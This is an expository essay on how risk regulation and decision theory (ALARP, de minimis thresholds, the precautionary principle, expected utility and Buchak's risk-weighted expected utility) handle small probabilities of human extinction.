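### Where ALARP gives out

The ALARP test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, not the remaining risk with the benefits of the activity. Under the note for inspectors, risks are ALARP once neither the operator nor HSE can identify any further measure that looks reasonable. An experiment with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing extinction would meet both the individual limit and the ALARP test if nobody could think of a safeguard.

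Cancelling the experiment would be a safeguard, and HSE ranks avoiding a hazard above controlling it. But the "sacrifice" would then include everything the experiment might have achieved. The ALARP test was designed for decisions such as whether to fit a guard to a machine, and it offers little help in valuing those lost benefits.

In most cases inspectors compare the operator's precautions with good practice, meaning standards HSE has recognised after discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others, and make no calculation. For a new technology without such standards, HSE expects operators to follow whatever good practice does apply and then work out from first principles whether they can do more, which requires estimating how much each measure would reduce the risk. HSE warns its inspectors that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more even for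 industrial plant. The error could be far larger for an event that has never happened, and the £8.2 billion would be wrong by the same factor.

Periodic review is supposed to correct such errors. Operators have to reconsider their precautions as knowledge and technology improve, and HSE checks after a suitable interval whether its own decisions had the intended effect. HSE acknowledges that harm will still sometimes occur when a risk is ALARP, which is one reason to have contingency plans. But if an accident caused extinction, no one would be left to review what went wrong.

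Some review is still possible when a hazardous technology runs for years, because its operators can study near misses and tighten their controls before anything irreversible happens. They can't do this for a single act that either ends in disaster or passes without trouble.

### Outcomes too extreme to accept at any likelihood

HSE did not intend its numbers to settle every case. Where harm might be irreversible, it sees an "overriding need" for control measures, perhaps especially when the likelihood is very uncertain. Its demands become stricter as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm could be permanent or affect future generations. It will consider a ban if the benefits cannot justify the risk, and it may sometimes disregard the probability and consider only the consequences.

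HSE also believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". In its report on nuclear power, HSE similarly writes that a regulator's first question is whether the risk is so great "or the outcome so unacceptable that it must be refused altogether".

Human extinction belongs in this category if any outcome does, but HSE gives no threshold for it. HSE's examples of banned activities all involved known dangers that were hard to control or that the public would not accept, rather than a remote chance of a vast disaster. They include the manufacture of the potent carcinogen 2-naphthylamine, the use of certain lead glazes in potteries, and the employment of people under 18 in lead smelting.

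A closer precedent is HSE's position that it would not license a Chernobyl-type reactor in Britain. In that design, cooling water turning to steam can speed up the nuclear reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. HSE objects to how the reactor can fail, and its objection does not depend on an estimate of how often that would happen.

Taken literally, "however small the likelihood" would rule out almost everything, since hardly any activity has a provably zero chance of contributing to extinction. HSE's version of the precautionary principle suggests a limit, because it applies only if evidence or a plausible account of how serious harm would come about gives good reason to believe that it might occur. For example, a similar activity may be known to be dangerous, or a sound theory may have survived review by other experts.

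This narrows the list of dangers that deserve attention, but it gives no guidance on what to do about a plausible mechanism with a very small probability. In the report on nuclear power, HSE leaves decisions about whether to take major risks to public discussion, representative institutions and the law. For Canvey Island that meant Parliament, which could claim to represent the people living beside the plants, but no parliament has a similar claim to represent everyone exposed to a risk of extinction.

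## Can a probability be too small to count?

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which people treat a risk as if it were zero. Such a threshold can keep a ban on extinction risks from forbidding almost everything. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which the philosopher Martin Smith translates as "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Whether a chance of permanent loss can be small enough to ignore depends on why anyone should ignore small probabilities.

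### One in a million

American regulators often set the threshold for negligible risk at an added one in a million over a lifetime, which the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk* takes to be 70 years. HSE's broadly acceptable level is one in a million per year, so it allows about 70 times as much risk over a lifetime.

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, describes the thresholds below which agencies ignore a risk. The Environmental Protection Agency does not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site if the added cancer risk to highly exposed people is below one in a million. The Food and Drug Administration applies the same limit to some cancer-causing food additives. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration is much less strict and does not regulate a carcinogen if the added risk over a working life is well below one in 1,000. Adler also includes levees, many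 of which engineers design for a flood that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, ignoring larger floods. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one larger flood is 26%.

In 2002, the philosopher Martin Peterson looked for a principled basis for such thresholds. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) describes three candidates he rejected. A precise number is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why people should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. The natural level of a hazard is a poor guide, since radon is both natural and dangerous. Regulators also can't ignore harms just because nobody could detect them afterwards, since detection depends on how high the risk already was. If a chemical adds half a percentage point to a risk of death that was almost zero, doctors can identify its victims, but if the risk was already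 10%, the same number of extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation.

Peterson concluded that some probabilities are too small to count, that the threshold is vague, and that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even a risk this small can be ignored depends on how many people are exposed. In a world of 10^20 people, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each would kill about 100 million.

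Another approach is to ask the public. *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2025) describes research by Finkel and Johnson, who asked lay people which risks and costs are too small to matter. Finkel and Johnson complain that conventional analysis would reject charging 100 million people $1 each to remove a 1-in-100 risk from 1,000 others. A dollar is trivial to each person who pays it, but the total is $100 million to prevent harm to about ten people, and the money might protect more people elsewhere.

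### Limited attention, or no weight at all

Adler argues that someone who could consider every possibility without any time or effort would not need a threshold for ignoring small probabilities. In a calculation of expected welfare, halving an outcome's probability halves its weight, however small the probability. Moral theories based on rights do not supply a threshold either. If a man plays Russian roulette with a stranger for thrills, using a bomb with a 1-in-10-million chance of exploding, and it explodes, he has surely wronged the stranger.

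Officials have limited time, and a threshold can spare them from analysing trivial hazards. Adler accepts this as a possible defence of thresholds, but says nobody has shown which ones it justifies. An official would have to do an analysis to find out whether skipping it would be a mistake.

The claim that tiny probabilities have no weight is much stronger, and it is older than any of these agencies. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces it to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and his puzzle about a coin game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on (Rethink Priorities, *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*). A half chance of $2 is worth $1, as is a quarter chance of $4, and each further prize adds another $1. The number of possible prizes is unlimited, so the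 expected payoff is infinite, although the player will probably win $4 or less. Bernoulli proposed ignoring the very improbable outcomes.

Later writers suggested where to draw the line. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he allows people to choose different thresholds within reason. Nicholas Smith argued that people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to. The coin game is worth about $13 at Buffon's threshold and about $50 at Monton's.

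In Lundgren and Stefánsson's simplest objection, a committee is choosing between two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will use the playground is below the threshold and has no weight, the paints are equally good. That is plainly wrong, because the committee could choose the safer paint at no extra cost.

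The example refutes the bolder claim but not the administrative one, that officials may ignore small risks to save effort. That reason doesn't apply to a risk an official has already found and can avoid without giving anything up. Some philosophers let tiny probabilities break ties, which solves the paint problem, but Kosonen finds that their theories still go wrong in more complicated cases.

### Small risks add up

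Suppose a chemical gives each of a million people a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. If they live in 10,000 villages of a hundred people, each village has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing someone. A village council might decide to ignore that risk, but about ten people will die across the country.

Kosonen describes a person who fires into the air to celebrate, delighting a large crowd. The bullet will probably hit someone, but each person's chance of being hit is below the threshold. If everyone ignores that chance, the shot looks good for every person there.

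The same reasoning can prevent people from averting a disaster. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is approaching, and many independent defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If 50,000 systems each have a 1-in-20,000 chance and all of them fire, the chance of success is 92%. But under Buffon's threshold, each operator ignores the chance that their own system will succeed and doesn't fire, to save the small cost, so the asteroid hits. The choice of threshold may also matter in real cases. A *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future gives a conservative estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That reduction is large enough to count under Condorcet's threshold but not under Buffon's.

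The natural reply is to apply the threshold to a whole policy or lifetime rather than to each act. Wearing a seatbelt on one long drive barely changes the chance of dying, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can therefore still have good reason to wear a seatbelt on every drive.

This works for seatbelts because a lifetime of driving is easy to picture. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that a regulator assessing a new chemical would have to consider everyone it might affect in the long run, as well as other chemicals people may introduce later. If regulators apply a threshold to each decision separately, they can permit many small risks that together make a death almost certain, but applying it to all the decisions at once requires forecasts nobody can make and saves no effort.

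In a reply, the risk analysts Aven and Seif nevertheless defend thresholds as useful in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren answer them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Aviation offers a rough compromise, since it caps the combined probability of all failure conditions and sets the limit for each one as a share of that cap.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

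Martin Smith poses a problem that arises even with a single decision. Suppose the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 15,000, and a house has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing asbestos. The owner should take the risk seriously. But if there are two types of asbestos, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance of being present, the owner can list them separately and ignore both.

Kosonen suggests treating outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad, which would put two equally harmful types back together. Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation, like a short bus ride that takes an hour because the bus broke down. Finding one type or the other is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal one, so dividing them doesn't affect whether the overall risk can be ignored.

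In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object that abnormal outcomes are often the worst. For example, extreme levels of radon are both more abnormal and more harmful than ordinary levels. Smith's theory lets decision makers set the threshold so that such cases count, but Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that the theory then gives little guidance. Smith answers their objections in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines possible changes to the theory. The difficulty looks severe for existential risks, because almost any route to extinction would need a special explanation.

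Making a decision early can also hide a risk. To adapt one of Kosonen's cases to Buffon's threshold, suppose that a machine has a 49% chance of causing a disaster and a 51% chance of producing a trivial benefit. Nobody sensible would switch it on. But suppose engineers must decide in advance whether to switch it on in a situation that has a 1-in-5,000 chance of arising. They ignore the disaster because its chance is now 0.98 in 10,000, just below the threshold, but they count the benefit, whose chance is 1.02 in 10,000. They therefore plan to switch the machine on, however bad the disaster would be, and would even pay to stop themselves from changing their minds if the situation arose.

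A threshold based only on probability also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing a hat the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing a species. In 1985, the risk analyst Fiksel proposed applying the threshold to expected loss instead. This fixes the most serious part of the problem, since even a very small risk of human extinction has a large expected loss. But small expected losses can still add up, and the two playground paints are still not equally good.

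### The price of having no threshold

Without a threshold below which probabilities are ignored, very small chances of vast gains or losses can determine every decision. In a case known as Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, the expected gain is a million happy days. If a sceptic thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can compensate by promising more days.

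Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem is hard to escape. In their example, a person is certain to receive something good. She can accept a 1% cut in her chance of getting it, from 100% to 99%, if the prize becomes ten times better. She can repeat the trade, each time cutting her current chance by 1%, and after 1,375 trades her chance is below one in a million. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements always leaves things better, she should prefer the final gamble to the sure thing. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this result reckless. They call a theory timid if it implies that she should refuse one of the trades, however large the gain. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C.

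A fixed threshold does not avoid the choice. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, someone who puts no upper limit on value would still give up any sure good for a chance just above the threshold of a large enough prize. If the chance fell slightly below the threshold, no prize would be large enough. Putting an upper limit on value creates a different problem. Kosonen shows that once there are enough happy lives to bring total value close to the limit, a chance of avoiding one headache can matter more than an equal chance of adding a vast number of happy lives.

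The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless conclusion. As Kosonen explains his argument, he compares a modest but certain good with a tiny chance of an enormous one, then adds to both options some unrelated value of unknown size, such as the amount of happiness in distant galaxies. If that value is uncertain in the right way, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given total once the galaxies are counted. The gamble is then better with the galaxies included, so it must be better for at least one particular amount of happiness they might contain. But a fixed amount of distant happiness that doesn't depend on the choice should not affect the decision, so the gamble is also better by itself.

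Each step is plausible, but the conclusion undermines two of them. Bernoulli's coin game can be played with happy lives as prizes, and a second game can add one life to every prize. The second game is clearly better. But every prize it pays is finite, and under a reckless theory, the chance to play the first game is worth more than any finite prize. No possible result of the second game is therefore as good as the first game, so by Wilkinson's reasoning about the galaxies, the second game is not better. Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive, and neither side has an argument strong enough to settle whether humanity should take a real gamble.

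### Precaution with an escape clause

People who give priority to avoiding catastrophe often appeal to the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection of the environment. Under stronger versions, people should take precautions, or give up the activity, even when an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead.

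In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) argues that a strong version of the principle needs an exception, because otherwise the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit. The exception could tolerate either small differences in risk or any risk below a threshold. He proves that each option violates a condition he thinks any good rule for public policy should meet. His proofs require only that people can compare some likelihoods, so they apply even when exact probabilities are unknown.

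Both proofs assume that a better chance of ordinary benefits can make up for some increase in the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson calls this condition Weak Archimedes. His example is AI research, which most people endorse for benefits such as fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses, even though it plausibly makes a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose the rule tolerates differences in risk of up to 1 in 10,000. Policy 2 has a risk 1 in 100,000 higher than policy 1, but its benefits make up for this, so it is at least as good. Policy 3 compares with policy 2 in the same way, and so on up to policy 12. Since each policy is at least as good as the one before, the second condition, Transitivity, requires policy 12 to be at least as good as policy 1. But policy 12's risk is 11 in 100,000 higher than policy 1's, which exceeds the tolerance, so the rule ranks policy 1 above policy 12 and contradicts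 the ranking that Transitivity requires.

Transitivity is hard to give up, because someone who gave it up could accept every step to policy 12 and then want to go back to the start. Doubting that benefits can make up for the extra risk at every step is easier. A defender of the rule could accept the first few increases and refuse the rest, or accept smaller and smaller increases whose total never exceeds the tolerance. Either way, the defender limits the total, which is much like the other escape clause.

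That clause satisfies Transitivity. Suppose the rule sets a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and that each of two farm chemicals would add a risk of 6 in 100,000 but bring enough benefit to make up for it. Considered alone, approving each chemical is at least as good as banning it. But approving both brings the risk to about 12 in 100,000, which is above the threshold, so under the rule, banning both is better. This violates what Stefánsson calls Sub-alternative Dominance, the condition that if one option is at least as good as another in every part, it is at least as good overall.

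He applies this condition only where the parts do not affect one another. Someone might reasonably prefer a few drinks on any particular evening but not on every evening of the year, because the harm from one evening's drinking depends on the drinking on other evenings. Two chemicals might likewise be more dangerous together. His result holds even without such interactions.

Stefánsson grants that violating this condition may not be a real inconsistency. He stresses the practical problem that a regulator could not safely assess chemicals one by one, but would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever submit. This seems easier to accept than a failure of Transitivity. A family may be able to afford either of two holidays but not both, and nobody would call its budget irrational. A ceiling on total risk works the same way, although it is hard to manage when many governments and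 companies share it. It is also timid, as every threshold is, because no benefit can justify more risk once the total reaches the ceiling.

### Catastrophes that are merely possible

Stefánsson's proofs do not apply where people cannot even compare likelihoods. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) considers catastrophes that people may know little about except that they are possible. Because so much is at stake, further investigation always seems worthwhile, and investigating a single such possibility could take all of humanity's money and time.

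Munthe considers it arbitrary to ignore possibilities because the evidence for them falls below some cut-off. The cut-off is meant to determine how much effort people should spend on investigating a possibility, but they would need to know that already to choose the cut-off.

Munthe proposes two ways to stop. One relies on finding an option that is "good enough". The developers of a new crop, for instance, could release it at once, never release it, or study its ecological effects for a shorter or longer time before deciding. If a moderate period of study is good enough, a shorter one is irresponsible and a longer one is much harder to justify. Munthe admits he has not worked out what makes an option good enough.

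The other way, which he slightly prefers, is to set the end point of the investigation in advance. People are reluctant to begin a vast project without a clear plan, and once they have begun, they find reasons to continue. The end point may be somewhat arbitrary as long as it works reasonably well. This resembles the administrative case for thresholds, but it limits the effort spent investigating without discounting the danger. Researchers who finish a two-year study without finding a danger still have to make the main decision, which is whether two years was long enough to have found one.

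### When the gamble is taken only once

The objection that small risks add up doesn't apply to a gamble that is taken only once, but few gambles are. A collider run is one of many, and a laboratory's dangerous experiment may have counterparts in other countries. Anyone who wants to ignore a risk because it is taken only once has to show that nobody will take a comparable one later, which requires the same kind of forecast that the regulator of chemicals cannot make. A single act can also go wrong in several ways, and their probabilities add up. Twenty separate causes of disaster, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million, have a total probability of 1 in 100,000.

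Limited attention is a good reason to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of losing a hat, but a very poor reason to ignore the same chance of human extinction. On HSE's figures, removing that extinction risk would be worth £8.2 billion, so a £10 million study with a fair chance of preventing the disaster would be well worth the money. If the probability were below about 1 in 820 million, even a study certain to prevent extinction would not be worth £10 million. A threshold calculated this way at least has a justification, and it falls as the stakes rise. But applying it requires a rough idea of the probability before paying for a better estimate, and even that may be unavailable for an unprecedented event.

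## Does expected utility make sense for a gamble taken only once?

Weighing a £10 million study against a 1-in-820-million chance of extinction makes sense only if multiplying a loss by its probability correctly measures how much the risk matters. For an insurer it clearly does, because the insurer pays claims on thousands of policies and its profit depends on the average. But someone who gambles only once gets one of the possible outcomes rather than the average.

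### The long-run defence

One reason for maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that if someone repeats the same gamble many times, the average gain per trial is very likely to be close to the gamble's expected value. For example, a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 has an expected value of $50, and over a hundred tosses the average gain has about a 96% chance of lying between $20 and $80.

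But people rarely face the same gamble a hundred times, and they choose a career or a spouse only once or a few times. The blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* extends the long-run argument to a series of different decisions. If their outcomes are independent, the total gain will probably be close to the sum of the expected values. This requires that no decision has vastly higher stakes than the rest, since otherwise the total depends almost entirely on how that one turns out. The post calls this assumption fairly realistic. That may be true of ordinary life, but a gamble that risks human extinction violates the assumption. The argument can also fail when one loss prevents any later gambles.

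The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that probability has meaning only for inferences that people repeat indefinitely, and he saw that this view made single choices a problem. He imagined a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card everlasting misery. Peirce admitted that it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the mostly red pack, even though he will draw only once.

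Peirce's solution was for the man to care about everyone who will ever face a choice like his, which makes his draw one of a series made by an unlimited community. This doesn't help if the black card stands for extinction, because drawing it would end the community too.

The example does show that probabilities can guide a single choice, but not that people should maximise expected utility. Both packs offer the same two prizes, so almost any sensible rule favours the pack with the better chance of the good one. These rules lead to different choices only when one option has a better chance and the other a better prize.

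### A defence without repetition

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that applies to single choices. It concerns one person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem assumes that these preferences obey four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
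- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when the other 90% is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other probability.

To see how expected utility follows, suppose the best outcome is lasting prosperity, with a utility of 1, and the worst is extinction, with a utility of 0. If a person regards the present world as exactly as good as a gamble with a 99.9% chance of prosperity and a 0.1% chance of extinction, then the present world has a utility of 0.999.

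Now she considers a technology with a 60% chance of bringing prosperity, a 39.98% chance of changing nothing and a 0.02% chance of causing extinction. Independence lets her replace "changing nothing" with the gamble she considers just as good. The technology is then equivalent to a gamble with about a 0.06% chance of extinction and prosperity otherwise. Doing without it is equivalent to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of extinction, so she should accept the technology. She has calculated its expected utility, about 0.9994, without assuming that anyone will repeat the choice.

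But the 0.1% came from her own preferences. Someone else might regard the present world as equivalent to a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. He would refuse the technology and also obey the axioms. The theorem therefore requires consistent preferences but sets no limit on extinction risk, and it doesn't imply that extinction is only eight billion times as bad as one death.

Continuity and independence are the axioms that matter most here. Someone who refuses any chance of extinction, however small, whatever the gain, violates continuity, but this rule would forbid almost every action.

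Independence is more controversial. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, adapts a case from the economist Maurice Allais. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. Bet A pays $3,500 if the ticket is numbered 2 to 34, and bet B pays $2,400 if it is numbered 1 to 34. Neither pays otherwise. A cautious person might choose A, because a 33% chance of $3,500 looks better than a 34% chance of $2,400. But if she learns that the winning ticket is one of the first 34, she might prefer B, which now pays $2,400 for certain. Independence rules out this combination, because tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either bet and so should make no difference. Many people find the combination reasonable even after someone points this out.

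Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took probabilities as given, a serious limitation for unprecedented events. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but he had to assume that for every outcome, some act produces it whatever happens. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Luce and Suppes objected that these acts would include one that brings everyone total bliss even if a meteor wipes out the human race.

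### Samuelson's colleague

The best-known argument about single and repeated gambles began when the economist Paul Samuelson offered his lunch colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. Samuelson writes in *Risk and Uncertainty* that one colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take a hundred such bets. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000. He would come out ahead if he won at least 34 of them, and the chance of a net loss is about 1 in 2,300.

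Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility cannot have both preferences if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series, from $9,900 below their present wealth to $19,800 above it.

The proof works backwards. Suppose he has already played 99 bets. Whatever the results, his wealth is still in that range, so one more bet would lower his expected utility. Because this is true for every possible result of the first 99 bets, it is true on average, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

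The proof fails without the condition. Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who would accept the bet when richer might reasonably accept a long series now. The condition is also demanding. Thoma (2019) calculates in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that if the colleague satisfies it and maximises expected utility, another dollar when he is $2,000 richer can be worth at most 0.2% as much to him as a dollar he would lose in the first bet, so he refuses the hundred bets because large winnings would add almost nothing of value for him.

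Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, shows that repetition can make a gamble less attractive even without Samuelson's condition. Whelan considers people who become more willing to take a given risk as they grow richer, a standard assumption in economics. With one common utility function, a person needs wealth of $401 to accept a single bet but $1,103 to accept eleven. Eleven losses would leave someone with $1,103 almost nothing, and on this function the last few dollars are extremely valuable.

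Some economists conclude from Samuelson's theorem that the colleague was irrational. Others, including Matthew Rabin, think that refusing the hundred bets would be crazy, and blame expected utility theory instead.

Stefánsson traces their disagreement to an assumption called Event-Wise Dominance. Under this principle, if the colleague would rather stop after 99 bets whatever their results, he must prefer 99 bets to 100. But in half of the ways all hundred tosses could land, he wins the last bet and would be glad to have taken it, so the principle is less obvious than it seems. A weaker principle, which compares the options only once every toss is settled, is not enough for the proof. Anyone who accepts the cautious person's preferences in the ticket example has already rejected the stronger principle, so the theorem can't show that such people are irrational without assuming what they deny.

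Samuelson also pointed out that, contrary to a common belief, an insurer does not become safer just by insuring more ships. Insuring twice as many doubles the most it can lose, and its owners are safer only if each holds a smaller share of the total. The colleague should therefore have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, which divide one risk into small parts, rather than a hundred full-sized bets, which add risks together. Nobody can divide an extinction risk this way, because each person bears the whole of it.

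### What people do when they play once or many times

The colleague's preferences are common, and psychologists have tested whether people choose more consistently when they expect to play a gamble many times. One test uses the "certainty effect", which resembles the ticket example. Many people prefer $60 for certain to an 80% chance of $100. When both probabilities are divided by four, they often prefer a 20% chance of $100 to a 25% chance of $60. This switch is inconsistent with expected utility theory in a single play, because dividing both probabilities by four cannot change which option has the higher expected utility.

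Keren and Wagenaar (1987) asked some participants to choose between gambles they would play once, and others to choose between gambles they would play ten times. They used a 99% chance in place of certainty. The certainty effect appeared with one play but not with ten. In another experiment, a similar effect involving very small probabilities disappeared when participants chose for a hundred plays.

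Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, studied a different inconsistency. People often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price to sell the second bet. In their first experiment, 55 students chose between pairs of bets and also priced them. Leaving out pairs that students priced equally, about 52% showed this reversal when the bets were played once, and 29% when they were played ten times. In a second experiment with 90 students, the reversal was no longer statistically significant at a hundred plays, but the total number of inconsistent answers, including those in the opposite direction, did not fall significantly.

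People's willingness to take a risk also depends on how it is presented. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, Benartzi and Thaler (1999) found that many people who turned down a series of bets accepted it once they saw the distribution of possible totals. Workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns.

The largest of these investigations, *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016), weakens the case that repetition makes people consistent. It included seven studies with 2,391 participants, who chose between gambles to be played 1, 10 or 100 times. On average, repetition reduced the certainty effect and the small-probability effect but did not eliminate them. Stressing the number of plays did not help much, even in two studies whose questionnaires contained the words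 "one hundred" 34 times. Neither prompts to think about the long run nor skill with numbers reliably changed the results, and the effects persisted in a study that paid real money. DeKay and colleagues also reanalysed Keren and Wagenaar's data and found strong evidence that repetition had reduced the small-probability effect, but the reduction in the certainty effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.087).

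These experiments show how people choose, but not how they should choose. People who are more consistent over a hundred plays may be correcting a mistake they make with single gambles, or they may have good reasons to treat single and repeated gambles differently, and the data fit both explanations.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The colleague can be rational under a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. In ordinary expected utility theory, he is cautious because each extra dollar is worth less to him as he gets richer. In Buchak's theory, someone can value every dollar equally and still give the worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

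To calculate risk-weighted expected utility (REU), list the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u1, u2, u3 and so on. Start with the worst, which the person is sure to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much:

REU = u1 + r(p2) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2) + …

Here p2 is the probability of getting u2 or better, p3 is the probability of getting u3 or better, and r is the person's risk function. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak often uses r(x) = x², which gives a half chance of an improvement a weight of only a quarter. If the colleague values each dollar equally, a single bet is worth:

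−100 + (1/2)² × 300 = −25

He should refuse the single bet. With r(x) = x², the REU of any gamble equals the average result of the worse of two independent attempts, because the chance that both attempts reach a certain level is the square of the chance that a single attempt does. Over a hundred bets, two attempts will usually have similar totals, so counting only the worse one lowers the value little. By this rule the series is worth about $4,155 to him (Thoma gives $4,005), and he should accept it, as he should any series of three or more bets.

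Suppose a gamble has a 1% chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings some benefit. The chance of extinction in two attempts is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so under the rule, the 1% risk counts as about 2%.

Suppose a gamble adds utility G if it succeeds and loses utility L if it causes extinction, both compared with refusing. Expected utility theory permits the gamble if the probability of extinction, p, is below G/(G + L). Buchak's theory instead requires the weight on extinction, 1 − r(1 − p), to be below G/(G + L). For small p and a smooth risk function r, this weight is close to r′(1) × p, where r′(1) is the slope of the risk function at certainty. The largest acceptable probability is therefore smaller by a factor of about r′(1), which is 2 when r(x) = x².

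The table gives results for several risk functions, assuming extinction is a million times as bad as the benefit is good. The last column shows what a 99% chance of $100 would be worth to someone with each risk function if they valued every dollar equally.

| Risk function | Weight on a 1% risk of extinction | Largest acceptable risk | Value of a 99% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (expected utility) | 1% | About 1 in 1 million | $99 |
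| x² | 1.99% | About 1 in 2 million | $98 |
| x^10 | 9.6% | About 1 in 10 million | $90 |
| x^1,000,000 | Almost 100% | About 1 in 1 trillion | Almost nothing |

Ordinary risk weighting therefore can't move a limit by many orders of magnitude. To lower the limit from one in a million to one in a trillion, a person would need a risk function so extreme that a 99% chance of $100 would be worth almost nothing. By comparison, changing the slope of the FN line moved the limit for extinction by a factor of 164 million.

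A risk function could avoid this result if it were ordinary over most of its range and dropped very steeply just below certainty. But the same steep drop would apply to all small risks, including the risk of being hit by a car while crossing a road for ten dollars. Someone who wants a far stricter limit for extinction alone has to argue that extinction is far worse than others believe, and expected utility theory already allows for that.

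### A lifetime of choices

Thoma argues that Buchak's theory makes even less difference than this in everyday life, because people face risky choices all the time. Her example is a commuter who can cycle, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be late or early. Suppose the possible results have the same utilities as the colleague's bet and the risk function is x². The commuter should cycle both times if she plans two journeys together, but take the train every time if she plans three together, even though the journeys themselves are the same.

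Thoma thinks rational people should try to choose as they would if they considered their whole lives. If they also plan for the whole series of choices and stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice, then under Buchak's rule they treat small gambles almost exactly as they would under expected utility theory. They could avoid this by considering fewer choices at once or by not sticking to their plans. But Buchak's theory would then give the commuter little guidance, because it would permit either option depending on how she framed the choice.

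Defenders of risk aversion can reply that nobody can make tomorrow's choice today. Suppose the colleague is offered his hundred bets one at a time. He will refuse the last one because no others will follow. Knowing this, he will refuse the ninety-ninth as well, and so on back to the first. He takes none of the bets, although he would have paid a good deal to commit himself to all hundred. That is unfortunate for him, but he prefers each refusal when he makes it. If failing to cooperate with his later selves made him irrational, two people who fail to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma might be irrational too, even though each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

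In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson accepts much of Thoma's reasoning but finds large exceptions. He proves that under any continuous risk function, someone who faces enough repetitions will favour the option with the higher expected value, but the number required may be more than a lifetime allows. In his example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. If the donor's utility is the square root of the number cured, the risky option becomes better only after about 2,540 repetitions.

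For Buchak's theory with r(x) = x², the correct figure is about 320,000, not the 11 Wilkinson gives. Eleven attempts have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone, so a cautious donor would clearly prefer eleven certain cures. The correction makes Wilkinson's case stronger.

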